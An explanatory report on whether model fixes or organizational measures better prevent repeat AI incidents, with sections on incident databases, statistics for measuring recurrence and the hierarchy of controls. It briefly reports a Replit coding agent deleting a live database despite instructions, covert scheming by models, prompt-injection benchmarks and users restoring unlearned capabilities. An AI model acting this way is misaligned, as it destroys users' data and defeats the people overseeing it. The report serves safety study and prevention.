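# Model fixes and organizational safety management in preventing repeat AI incidents

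## Two kinds of remedy for AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system harms people, property or rights, or nearly does. Those responsible can then try to stop it from happening again with two kinds of remedy. A model fix changes the system itself, while an organizational measure changes the people, rules or institutions involved in building, buying, using and overseeing it.

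The Air Canada chatbot case, described in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the difference between the two kinds of remedy. The chatbot on the airline's website told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had given misleading information. The airline promised to update the chatbot but refused to refund the customer, who had paid full fares. A civil resolution tribunal in British Columbia then ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

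Updating the chatbot is a model fix. Engineers could make it look up the current fare policy before answering, or have it pass all refund questions to a person. An organizational measure would leave the software unchanged. The airline could make one employee responsible for checking the chatbot's answers whenever a fare rule changes, or allow its refund staff to honor a wrong answer without a legal fight. Customers would still sometimes get wrong answers, but they would no longer lose money because of them. The tribunal's order acts indirectly, by giving the airline a financial reason to adopt one of these remedies.

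### The main remedies

Developers and operators have several ways to change a system:

- Retraining: developers train the model further, on new or corrected data, so that it produces fewer outputs of the kind that caused the harm.
- A new version: the developer replaces the model with a different one.
- An evaluation that blocks release: the developer turns the failure into a test and does not ship any version that fails it.
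- A guardrail: a filter or restriction around the model blocks certain inputs, outputs or actions. The model may still generate the bad output, but the user never receives it.
- A software update: engineers change the code around the model, such as the data it can consult or the conditions under which it switches on.

Organizational measures are more varied, partly because more kinds of institution can take them:

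- Procedures tell staff what they may do with an output, for example that nobody acts on it until a second person has checked it.
- Staffing and training provide reviewers who have the time and the skill to notice errors.
- Procurement rules set out what a buyer demands of a supplier, such as test results on the buyer's own data.
- Reporting channels let workers, users and affected people pass on errors and near misses without fear of punishment.
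- Oversight and law allow managers, regulators and courts to inspect, fine, order changes or forbid a use.
- Withdrawal takes a system out of service. The model stays as it was, and the decision concerns whether anyone uses it.

A safety management system combines several of these in one ongoing process for finding hazards, controlling them and learning from reports. A quality management system is a provider's documented procedures for ensuring that its products meet their requirements, including after sale.

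The two kinds of remedy sometimes overlap. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) discusses the fatal crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, when the car's Autopilot driver-assistance feature did not brake for a truck crossing the highway. US investigators found that the system could not identify the truck and that its design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods. Dobbe sees two ways to deal with the faulty vision system: make it able to detect such trucks, or confine it to situations in which its mistakes cannot create a hazard. The second remedy could be a model fix, if the manufacturer enforced the limit in software, or an organizational measure, if a regulator imposed it as a rule for drivers.

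### How each remedy reduces harm

A simple equation relates the remedies to the harm they are supposed to reduce:

harmful outcomes = uses × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Uses are the times people rely on the system, counted in searches, patients, miles or decisions. The error rate is the share of uses in which the system gives a wrong and potentially harmful output. The catch rate is the share of those errors that people or procedures stop before they do damage. Suppose an organization uses a system 10,000 times, with an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 60%. The system makes 500 errors, staff stop 300 of them, and 200 people come to harm.

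Retraining, new versions and guardrails lower the error rate. An evaluation that blocks release keeps versions with a high error rate away from users. Procedures, staffing and training mostly raise the catch rate. Withdrawing a system reduces the number of uses, to zero if the withdrawal is complete. A partial restriction removes only some uses, and it helps most when those are the uses in which the system errs most. Some organizational measures lower the error rate instead. For example, a hospital that refuses to buy a system without local test results may end up with a more accurate one. Reporting channels don't directly change the error rate, the catch rate or the number of uses, but they supply the information needed to change them.

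In the example, halving the error rate to 2.5% reduces the harms from 200 to 100. Raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% has the same effect, as does halving the number of uses. Because the terms multiply, halving the error rate and raising the catch rate to 80% together leave 50 harms. The second remedy then prevents 50 harms instead of the 100 it would have prevented alone.

Improving one term can also worsen another. *Safety in Context* (2025), the record of a June 2024 workshop held by the US National Academies, reports a concern from David Bates of Harvard University that people will oversee AI less closely as its accuracy improves. If the error rate halves and the catch rate falls from 60% to 20%, the organization is back at 200 harms. Growth in use can also offset a fix. If a company halves its error rate while its business doubles, it will have as many harms as before, although each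 use is half as likely to cause harm. A test of any remedy therefore needs to record how much people used the system.

The equation gives a lost refund and a death the same weight unless the analyst separates them. It also assumes that harm begins with a wrong output, and much of the disagreement over remedies is about how often that is true.

### The case for organizational measures

The argument for working on organizations comes largely from the study of industrial disasters. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply it to AI. (AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for the performance of a model.) They start from the premise that safety belongs to a whole system of people, machines, incentives and rules, so that nobody can establish it by testing the parts. From past accidents they draw six lessons that, in their view, the AI industry has yet to learn:

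- Organizations underestimate risk. Some engineers knew that cold could make a seal on the Challenger space shuttle fail, but their warnings did not decide the launch.
- Incentives favor growth and delivery over caution, as they did at Boeing during the development of the 737 MAX airliner.
- A permanent rush eats into safety margins. The US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to get it back into service faster, and later lost it.
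- Bad news does not travel upward. At Silicon Valley Bank an internal stress test revealed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.
- Safe components do not make a safe system. Kroll and colleagues read the Chernobyl disaster as an accident that arose from interactions between parts, without any specific component failing.
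- Designers push responsibility down to operators. After an Uber test car killed a person with a bicycle in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognize the victim.

On this account, alignment training, benchmarks, guardrails and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) improve components. Kroll and colleagues question the value of a bias benchmark or a security audit if leaders routinely ship products that fail it. They recommend independent critics, records that trace a design to the decisions behind it, protected channels for dissent, and regular rehearsals of failures. At the National Academies workshop, Missy Cummings of George Mason University proposed a chief AI officer in every organization that develops or integrates potentially harmful AI, and government oversight wherever an application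 could injure or kill. Also at the workshop, Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School stressed working conditions in which staff can raise concerns without fearing that they will look incompetent or negative.

Dobbe adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's blunter principle that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The equation explains part of this. An unreliable component can be tolerable if the catch rate is very high, while a reliable one can do great harm if millions of people use it and nobody checks it. The equation does not cover cases where harm grows as errors fall. Kroll and colleagues point out that this can happen when more accurate recognition makes surveillance more effective.

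Kroll and colleagues do not dismiss technical work, and they are also wary of their own remedies. Documentation can become a formality. Experiments have found that appointing a devil's advocate has limited effect when the dissent is not authentic. They also warn that management cannot simply impose a safety culture.

Kroll and colleagues give good evidence that organizational conditions contributed to disasters. Their evidence on how far a given measure would reduce harm is much weaker, because the cases are ones in which something went wrong, and nobody has counted the organizations that had the same faults and no accident. The researchers call the validation of new governance practices an open research problem. Their main positive example is site reliability engineering, which large technology platforms use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they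 will tolerate, and they accept delays to new features once a service exceeds that limit. Platforms have a motive to do this because outages cost them money. Where the harm falls on other people, Kroll and colleagues expect that regulation or outside pressure may have to supply the motive.

### The case for model fixes

Developers and many researchers in alignment (making AI systems behave as their makers intend) argue for model fixes because of their reach. One model can serve thousands of organizations, and when its developer fixes a defect, every user gets the fix at once. Procedures, by contrast, have to be set up, paid for and maintained by each organization. If 100 organizations like the one in the example each had 200 harms, the total would be 20,000. Halving the shared model's error rate would prevent 10,000 of those harms, while raising the catch rate to 80% at a single organization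 would prevent 100.

Model fixes also work where there is no organization to reform. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home has no colleague to check the answer, and a person who wants help with a crime will not follow a review procedure. In both situations, human checks are likely to stop almost no harmful outputs, so nearly all the protection has to come from the AI system.

However, a faulty update spreads as widely as a good one. Kroll and colleagues cite the improperly formatted update to a popular security tool that crashed computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Developers can also correct only the defects they know about. The maker of a general-purpose language model has no particular reason to know an airline's rules on bereavement fares, so a defect of that kind will probably remain until the airline deals with it.

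The two camps partly agree. Leveson, whose approach Kroll and colleagues follow, ranks redesign that removes a hazard altogether as the best remedy, ahead of any added control, and such a redesign may well be a change to the software. The two camps still disagree about whether work on the model alone can find the hazards that matter, and whether anyone in the organization has the authority to act on them when acting is expensive.

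### Which remedies organizations report

Popchanovska and colleagues offer the broadest picture of responses to AI incidents in practice. They collected 9,705 records from three public collections: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository, and the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Each record is based on one media article. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the responses reported in the article and gave each record up to five of 32 possible labels. It found no response to an AI incident in 2,803 records, and a formatting fault removed nine more, leaving 6,893 classified records with 23,994 labels.

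Two people labeled 300 of these records without seeing the model's choices. On an index of agreement from 0 (no labels in common) to 1 (identical sets), the two people scored 0.66 with each other, while the model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other. The model is therefore about as consistent as a human coder, though the task leaves much to judgment. Both the people and the model worked only from the labels' names, without definitions.

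The labels divide as follows. The last two rows come from subtracting and adding the study's published counts.

| Type of response | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process controls (investigation, testing, monitoring, recovery) | 34.6% | 33.1% | 30.4% |
| Transparency and accountability (reporting, disclosure, user recourse, training) | 29.7% | 26.6% | 26.1% |
| Governance and technical controls together | about 15% | about 15% | about 15% |
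| Restrictions, legal action, financial remedies and denial | about 21% | about 25% | about 29% |

Technical controls alone must therefore account for less than 15% of labels in each collection. Legal and regulatory action makes up 11.6% of labels in AIAAIC and 15.2% in the OECD monitor. Investigations are the most common single response, appearing in about 33% of all classified records, followed by incident reporting at about 31%. Neither reduces harm by itself. An investigation, for example, doesn't change the number of uses, the error rate or the catch rate until somebody acts on its findings.

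The technical share differs from the share of model fixes because Popchanovska and colleagues count security work, alignment, safety engineering and content filters as technical, but put testing under process controls and the disabling of a chatbot feature under restrictions. Journalists hear about lawsuits and fines, but companies rarely announce that they have retrained a model or rewritten an internal policy, so press-based data probably undercount both model fixes and internal organizational measures. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that its press-based records are likely to be only a subset of all incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of the AI Incident Database, found that the likelihood and substance of a response to a reported incident depend heavily on who built the technology, who was harmed and how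 badly.

The study does not record whether any response worked. It also gives an announced plan the same label as a completed one, so it does not establish that a response took place. For example, after errors came to light in its AI-written articles, the technology news site CNET corrected more than half of them and told staff in January that it would stop generating articles with AI. By February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again. Popchanovska and colleagues leave it to future work to link responses to later outcomes, including whether similar incidents recurred.

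## Measuring whether a remedy prevented recurrence

When a company announces that it has fixed a problem, it may mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence. Air Canada's promise to update its chatbot shows the differences:

1. Delivery: the airline made the update. A dated record of the change is enough to establish this. Recall completion figures, which count the cars that have received a repair, are evidence of the same kind.
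2. Behavior: the chatbot now answers questions about bereavement fares correctly. To find out, someone has to put the same questions to the old and new versions and compare the error rates. For an organizational measure such as a second reviewer, the equivalent is the catch rate. An auditor can slip known errors into the work and count how many the reviewer stops.
3. Outcome: fewer customers lose money because of wrong answers. This takes a count of affected customers before and after the update, and of how many people used the chatbot in each period.
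4. Cause: fewer customers lose money because of the update. This takes an estimate of how many would have lost money without it.

Any of these claims can be true even if the next is false. The airline could install an update that leaves the answers as bad as before. Better answers might not reduce losses if customers came to rely on the chatbot more. Losses could also fall because fewer people flew. Official forms do not always distinguish these claims. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's end date without defining it, so a company could enter the day it fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

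### Deciding what counts as a repeat

Recurrence means a later incident with the same kind of harm and the same failure mechanism, in the same system or a similar one. The AI Incident Database has a close equivalent, the "variant", which *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) defines as an event that shares similar causes, harms and system characteristics with an earlier incident. Both definitions require a judgment about how similar the incidents must be. If Air Canada's chatbot next misstated a baggage fee, an analyst looking for invented airline policies would count it as a repeat, but one looking only for errors about bereavement fares would not. An organization that chooses its definition after seeing later incidents can make almost any remedy look successful.

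*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests settling the definition in advance with a question that names the subjects, their opportunity for harm, the event to count and the period. For the airline, the question might be how many customers who ask the chatbot about refunds lose money because of a wrong answer each calendar year.

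Even then, the analyst has to choose a unit. Sidhu and colleagues list several counting problems that nobody has settled:

- when a single incident begins and ends
- whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many
- how to count harm that one model causes to many people, or through many separate deployments
- where a near miss ends and a realized incident begins, and whether events that harmed nobody should count at all.

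Whether incidents are counted by fault or by affected customer can reverse the result. Suppose a faulty update misleads 500 customers in one week, and after the fix two smaller faults mislead ten customers each. Incidents have doubled from one to two if each fault counts as an incident, but have fallen from 500 to 20 if each affected customer does.

### Exposure and reporting

A raw count of incidents depends on how much people use a system (its exposure), how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for US users who raise suicide or self-harm with a chatbot. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They combined estimates of total chatbot use with OpenAI's published figures on the share of its weekly users who have conversations about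 suicide or self-harm (about 0.15%) and on how often its successive models respond badly. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

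Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harmful conversations increased by two-thirds while the risk per conversation nearly halved. Someone looking only at the total would conclude that the safeguards had failed. The estimate is rough, though. After allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, the researchers gave 59% weight to exposure having risen and harm per conversation having fallen, 10% to both having risen, and 32% to the data being too unclear to classify. The improvement also comes entirely from OpenAI's figures for its own models, which the researchers applied to every other company's chatbots. Those figures describe the models' behavior, and nobody counted the people who came to harm.

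The same case shows that the number of reports can be a poor guide to the number of events. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of harms behind them rose from two to between 10,000 and 110,000. Two entries account for nearly all of the increase in estimated harms. One covers OpenAI's statement about its users and the other covers a review of harmful chatbot personas, so neither describes a single event. In the OECD's monitor, matching entries rose from eight to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

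A remedy can change how often people report incidents. If a company opens a hotline after an incident, recorded incidents will probably rise even if harm falls. If it starts punishing staff for errors, recorded incidents may fall while the harm continues. Good coverage is still possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that US aviation reporting systems, which draw on at least ten sources besides the main one, capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife.

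### Regression to the mean

Organizations tend to act after a period with unusually many incidents. Such a period is usually partly bad luck, so the next is likely to have fewer incidents whatever the organization does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Speed cameras are a well-studied example because British authorities put them where many accidents had recently happened.

*Costing lives or saving lives* (Mountain, Hirst and Maher, 2004) studied 62 speed cameras on 30 mph roads. Fatal and serious accidents near the cameras fell by 34%. The researchers attributed 6 percentage points of the fall to the cameras' effect on speed and 5 to reduced exposure, because some drivers chose other routes. The national trend explains about 5 more. The remaining 18 or so points, over half of the fall, were regression to the mean. The estimated effect of the cameras was therefore an 11% fall,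 with a 95% confidence interval from a 26% fall to a 9% rise, so it could have been due to chance. Injury accidents of all kinds are far more numerous, and for these, correcting for trend and regression to the mean made little difference. They fell by 26%, and the cameras accounted for 25 points.

To make the correction, the researchers estimated how many accidents each site should have expected before the camera arrived:

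expected = α × typical + (1 − α) × observed, where α = 1 / (1 + typical / K)

The typical number of accidents is what a statistical model predicts for roads of that kind, and K reflects how much similar roads differ. In one of the models, K is 1.9. If such a road typically has four accidents in a period and this one had ten, the weight α on the typical number is 0.32 and the expected number is about eight. A fall from ten to eight would therefore not be evidence that the camera reduced accidents.

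The weak point in correcting for regression to the mean is the estimate of the typical value. *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (Allsop, 2010) reviews a national evaluation in which this correction shrank the fall in fatal and serious collisions at one group of urban sites with mobile cameras from 51.6% to 17.6%. Allsop argues that the correction probably went too far. Engineers and police had picked roads with a history of speeding accidents, so the true average for those roads was probably higher than the model assumed. He accepts that some regression took place. In four areas, serious collisions or casualties at the future camera sites had risen from 757 in one three-year period to 910 in the next, which served as the baseline, while the national figure was falling.

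It is harder for AI developers than for road engineers to tell whether a remedy worked, because nobody has a model of how many incidents to expect from a typical chatbot or diagnostic tool. Developers can partly solve this by excluding the period that prompted the remedy from the baseline and using a longer, earlier period instead.

### How much data is enough

Often the first encouraging sign after a remedy is that the failure has not recurred. If a failure has probability p per use, and uses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact bound as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to 3/n, an approximation called the "rule of three".

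Suppose a chatbot used to give a harmful answer once in 10,000 conversations, and after a fix it goes 10,000 conversations without one. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its new failure rate is 3 in 10,000, three times the old rate. An unrepaired chatbot would have a clean run of that length 37% of the time. It takes about 30,000 clean conversations to bring the bound down to the old rate. The rule also assumes that any failure would have been noticed, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked. If only half of all failures are noticed, the bound doubles to about 6/n, where n is the number of conversations.

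When incidents continue at a lower rate, a different formula applies. *Sample size calculation for multicentre efficacy trials of blood-stage malaria antigens* gives the observation time that each of two groups needs in a trial, and it works equally well for the periods before and after a remedy:

time per period = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (a − b)² = 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

Here a and b are the rates before and after the remedy. The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall.

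| Incidents per year before | Incidents per year after | Years needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 36 | 37.2 |
| 40 | 20 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 200 | 0.12 (about six weeks) |

An organization that halves its incidents from four a year to two therefore needs nearly 12 years of records before the remedy and 12 after it. Hardly any AI system stays in use unchanged for that long. A dozen similar organizations with the same remedy can pool their records and collect as much evidence in a year as one collects in 12. Where exposure varies, the analyst can use incident rates per million miles or conversations, and the formula then gives the number of miles or conversations required.

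### Isolating the effect of one remedy

Suppose an airline retrains its chatbot, hires a reviewer and relaxes its refund rules in the same month, and complaints halve. Comparing complaints before and after cannot show how much each change contributed. Measuring the chatbot's error rate and the share of errors caught separately helps, since retraining should change the first and the reviewer the second. Introducing the remedies a few months apart would help more, but after a serious incident few managers will want to delay any of them.

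An interrupted time series deals with trends that were already under way. The analyst records the outcome at regular intervals, fits the trend before the remedy, and extends it to estimate what would have happened without the remedy. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method, and their *Corrigendum* (2020) gives the correct equation:

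Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂Xₜ + β₃(T − T₀)Xₜ

Yₜ is the outcome at time t, T is the time since the study began, and T₀ is when the remedy started. Xₜ is 0 before the remedy and 1 after it. β₀ is the starting level, β₁ is the trend before the remedy, β₂ is the sudden jump at the remedy, and β₃ is the change in slope. The paper's example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005. An analysis of 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, with at least 600 a month, found a drop of 11%. The paper advises analysts to decide in advance whether to expect a jump or a change in slope, because choosing whichever fits best can make a chance fluctuation look like an effect.

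Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues (2015), in *Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option*, call this design arguably the "next best" to randomization. It is still vulnerable to anything else that changes at about the same time. Three additions reduce that risk:

- A comparison group did not receive the remedy but went through the same outside events. It also has to have had a similar bad spell beforehand. Otherwise only the group with the remedy will regress to the mean, which, as *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns, is easy to mistake for an effect.
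- With a staggered rollout, different sites adopt the remedy on different dates. If harm drops at each site soon after its own date, a single outside event is an unlikely explanation. This suits software, because developers can release an update to some users first.
- Randomization leaves it to chance who gets the remedy, so luck and outside events should affect both groups alike. Researchers have tested a hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in this way.

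Randomization does not make rare incidents easier to study. The detection formula comes from randomized trials, so a trial of a remedy that cuts incidents from four a year to two would need the same 12 years of observation in each group.

### What incident databases can show

Public databases can show that a failure happened again, and one well-documented repeat is enough to refute a claim that a remedy eliminated the problem. They can't show that the failure has stopped, because an incident may go unrecorded if nobody notices it, connects it with AI or tells a journalist.

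Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Agent Incident Registry* that their registry cannot support estimates of failure rates or of whether controls work. It contains 487 records of events involving AI agents, which are systems that act through tools such as email or a code editor. For 390 of the records, the sources contain no information about how any safeguard performed, and people seldom report a safeguard that worked. The results also depend on the mix of sources. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm and most of the rest were demonstrations by researchers. Leaving out the ten sources with the most records raises the share involving real harm to 40%.

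Databases can also show repeat incidents that didn't happen. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a moving window of four days, so Mengesha and colleagues warn that it may record later coverage of an old incident as a new one. For example, it could count coverage of a lawsuit filed months after a death as a second death. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* describes software that links new reports to existing incidents, which should reduce such errors.

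No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often a defined type of AI incident recurred across many organizations after a remedy. The chatbot estimate by Mengesha and colleagues comes closest, but they concede that matching the available data to the dates of a policy intervention would be hard.

### Near misses and replay tests

When harm is rare, an organization can instead count near misses, which Wei and Heim define as events that could have caused harm but did not. A company with four harmful incidents a year might have 400 near misses, and it could detect a halving of near misses in about six weeks. The count is informative only if near misses and harms have the same causes and the remedy affects both. If the remedy is a reviewer who stops more errors, some errors that would have caused harm become near misses, so the number of near misses can rise because the remedy is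 working.

Sidhu and colleagues find that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. They also list open problems in monitoring. Nobody has settled whether companies should sort alerts by a common standard, or who should watch for incidents when the signs are scattered among cloud providers, model developers and application makers. Automated detectors have to keep up with new models and threats without overwhelming staff with alerts. Investigators want detailed logs, but these conflict with users' privacy. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

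A replay test gives faster evidence. The developer recreates the conditions of the original failure and runs the repaired system many times. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. A developer could give the repaired agent the same permissions on a copy of the database and run it 3,000 times with varied tasks and wording. If it never deleted the data, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.1% per run under those conditions.

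A test of a remedy has to resemble the failure the remedy is meant to prevent. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases that all involve an attacker planting instructions for the agent to find. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. An agent could therefore pass the whole benchmark and still delete a database when no attacker is involved.

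A replay test provides evidence only about behavior, but an organization can combine the error rate from the test with exposure and the share of errors staff catch to predict the number of harms. If it then records clearly more harms than predicted, either the test left out conditions that matter or staff are catching fewer errors than the organization assumed.

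## The hierarchy of controls and where AI remedies fall in it

After an incident, an organization usually has to choose a remedy before it has data on which one works. Safety engineers often start from the hierarchy of controls, a ranking of safety measures by how dependable they generally are. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) sets out five levels in its *Hierarchy of Controls*, with the most effective first:

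1. Elimination removes the hazard, as when a factory stops using a toxic chemical.
2. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based printing ink instead of solvent-based ink.
3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from people.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation, rest breaks or limits on who may enter a dangerous area.
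5. Personal protective equipment is what workers wear, such as gloves and respirators.

The order reflects how much each measure depends on people. Workers can't inhale a solvent that the factory no longer buys, but a respirator protects them only while they wear it correctly. Even a worker who follows a safety rule 99% of the time will break it 100 times in 10,000.

According to NIOSH, elimination and substitution can be the simplest and cheapest controls to adopt while engineers are still designing a process, and the hardest to add to an existing one. Anyone responding to an incident faces this difficulty because the system is already in use. NIOSH therefore accepts rules and protective equipment as stopgaps while an employer prepares stronger controls.

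The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) use a three-step version for products. Their *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for users. Built-in measures are likely to remain effective, whereas guards can fail, people can bypass them, and users may not follow instructions. ISO/IEC do not accept information as a substitute for safer design or guards. They also point out that employers can train workers and require protective procedures, which may not be possible in a home. Warnings are therefore likely to be a weak remedy for a consumer chatbot.

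### Ten AI remedies

The coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database on Replit can illustrate how AI remedies fit the hierarchy. The table uses NIOSH's test of how far a measure depends on people behaving correctly, and extends it to AI models because they, like people, do not respond correctly every time.

| Remedy | Kind | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a use: nobody runs the agent on live databases | Organizational | Elimination | The agent has no live data to delete |
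| Removing a permission: the agent's account can read data but not delete it | Either | Elimination | The agent cannot use a power it lacks, unless it finds another account |
| Retraining: the developer trains the model to leave live data alone | Model fix | Closest to substitution | A safer model replaces the old one, but it can still make the error |
| Hard-coded limit: software rejects every delete command during a freeze on changes | Model fix | Engineering | It works the same way each time, but only for commands the programmer foresaw |
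| Learned filter: a second model screens the agent's commands | Model fix | Engineering, but weaker | It checks every command and misjudges some |
| System prompt instruction: standing text tells the agent not to touch the database | Model fix | Administrative | The model has to follow the instruction each time |
| Human review: a person approves each deletion | Organizational | Administrative | The reviewer has to notice the error each time |
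| Training: staff learn how the agent can fail | Organizational | Administrative | Staff have to remember and apply the lesson |
| Policy: the company forbids use of the agent during a freeze | Organizational | Administrative | Staff have to know the rule and obey it |
| Warning: a message tells users that the agent may delete data | Either | Administrative (the last step in Guide 51) | Users have to read the message and act on it |

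Protective equipment has no exact counterpart. A backup copy may be the nearest, since it limits the damage without preventing the deletion.

Retraining is the hardest remedy to place in the hierarchy. ISO/IEC define inherently safe design to include any change to a product's design or operating characteristics, so retraining could qualify for the top step. However, they put design first because its effects tend to last, and a retrained model may still fail under unfamiliar conditions. NIOSH's advice to compare a substitute's new risks with the original ones also applies to retraining.

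Human review can also move up the hierarchy, depending on how an organization sets it up. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified safety measures at four UK National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. They counted a pharmacist who checks medicines on the ward as an administrative control. Prescribing software that would not release a prescription until a pharmacist had checked it counted as an engineering control. The software guarantees that a check takes place, though the pharmacist can still miss an error.

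The ranking therefore doesn't match the division between model fixes and organizational measures. Withdrawal is an organizational measure but ranks highest. A system prompt instruction is a technical change, but it works like a workplace rule, and the Replit agent reportedly deleted the database despite repeated instructions. Software updates can also rank differently from one another. Boeing's redesign of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in two 737 MAX crashes, built limits into the aircraft itself, while a car update that adds driver warnings still relies on drivers to heed them.

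A control can rank high in the hierarchy and still have a small effect. The organization in the earlier example has 500 errors and 200 harms because its staff catch 60% of errors. A hard-coded limit that always stops one kind of error, which makes up 10% of the total, would prevent 20 harms. A learned filter that stops 90% of all errors would prevent 180, if staff still catch 60% of the remaining errors.

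### The order of frontier AI mitigations

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, adapt Guide 51 to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose systems. They order safety measures by the level at which they act, and treat this as a guide to their relative effectiveness:

1. Data: developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model does not learn it.
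2. Model: developers shape behavior through further training, or use "unlearning" methods to remove a harmful capability.
3. System: monitoring, guardrails and controls that steer the model as it runs.
4. Ecosystem: documentation and incident reports that help other organizations protect themselves.

The top and bottom of this list fit the original ranking fairly well. A model that never learned how to make a weapon is like a factory that does not use the solvent. Documentation resembles information for users, and Ziosi and colleagues agree that it does not reduce risk directly.

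The middle fits less well, because the level a measure acts on does not determine its reliability. Removing the coding agent's permission to delete data is a system-level measure, so it would rank below training the agent not to delete data. By NIOSH's reasoning it should rank higher, since the agent can act against its training but cannot use a permission it lacks. The system level also includes both guardrails that block outputs automatically and monitoring, which helps only if an alert leads to action. Withdrawal is not on the list, and Ziosi and colleagues discuss halting or recalling a model separately, as a deployment decision.

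They also doubt that anyone can rank these measures reliably in advance. Early evidence suggests that data filtering can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model but cannot remove simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Unlearning suppresses harmful capabilities in most situations, but determined users can bring them back through prompts or further training.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stay closer to traditional safety engineering. They argue that developers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce any risk that is left, and finally decide openly whether to accept the rest. They treat guardrails and most safety training as risk reduction. One of their examples is a training method meant to reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that the method cut scheming from over 10% to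 under 1%, but somebody still has to take responsibility for the remaining risk.

### Evidence from workplaces and hospitals

The best evidence for the ranking comes from workplace accidents. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies of 120 interventions. Sixteen of the studies were randomized trials, 30 compared changes over time with a control group, and 54 measured outcomes repeatedly. Engineering controls, which in this review include elimination and substitution, reduced injuries more than other approaches did. They worked best when nobody at the workplace had to decide whether to use them. Safety training alone was ineffective.

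The review also supports some organizational measures. Interventions aimed at a group or organization worked better than those aimed at individual behavior, and combined programs had moderate to strong effects, especially if they included engineering controls. Regulation had smaller effects but can reach far more people. Only about a third of the studies were high quality, and the literature search ended in July 2015. Dyreborg and colleagues studied physical injuries in general and did not examine whether a particular incident recurred.

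Hospital research comes closer to the question of recurrence. After a serious event, many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, in which a team looks for the underlying causes and recommends actions. Researchers often grade these actions on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, give a detailed version:

- Strong actions include changes to buildings, standardized equipment, and forcing functions, which make the wrong action impossible. Visible action by leaders also counts as strong.
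- Medium actions include software changes, checklists, extra staff and audits.
- Weak actions include double checks, warnings, new policies and training.

This scale also cuts across the technical and the organizational, since leadership action outranks a software change. An ordinary human double check is weak.

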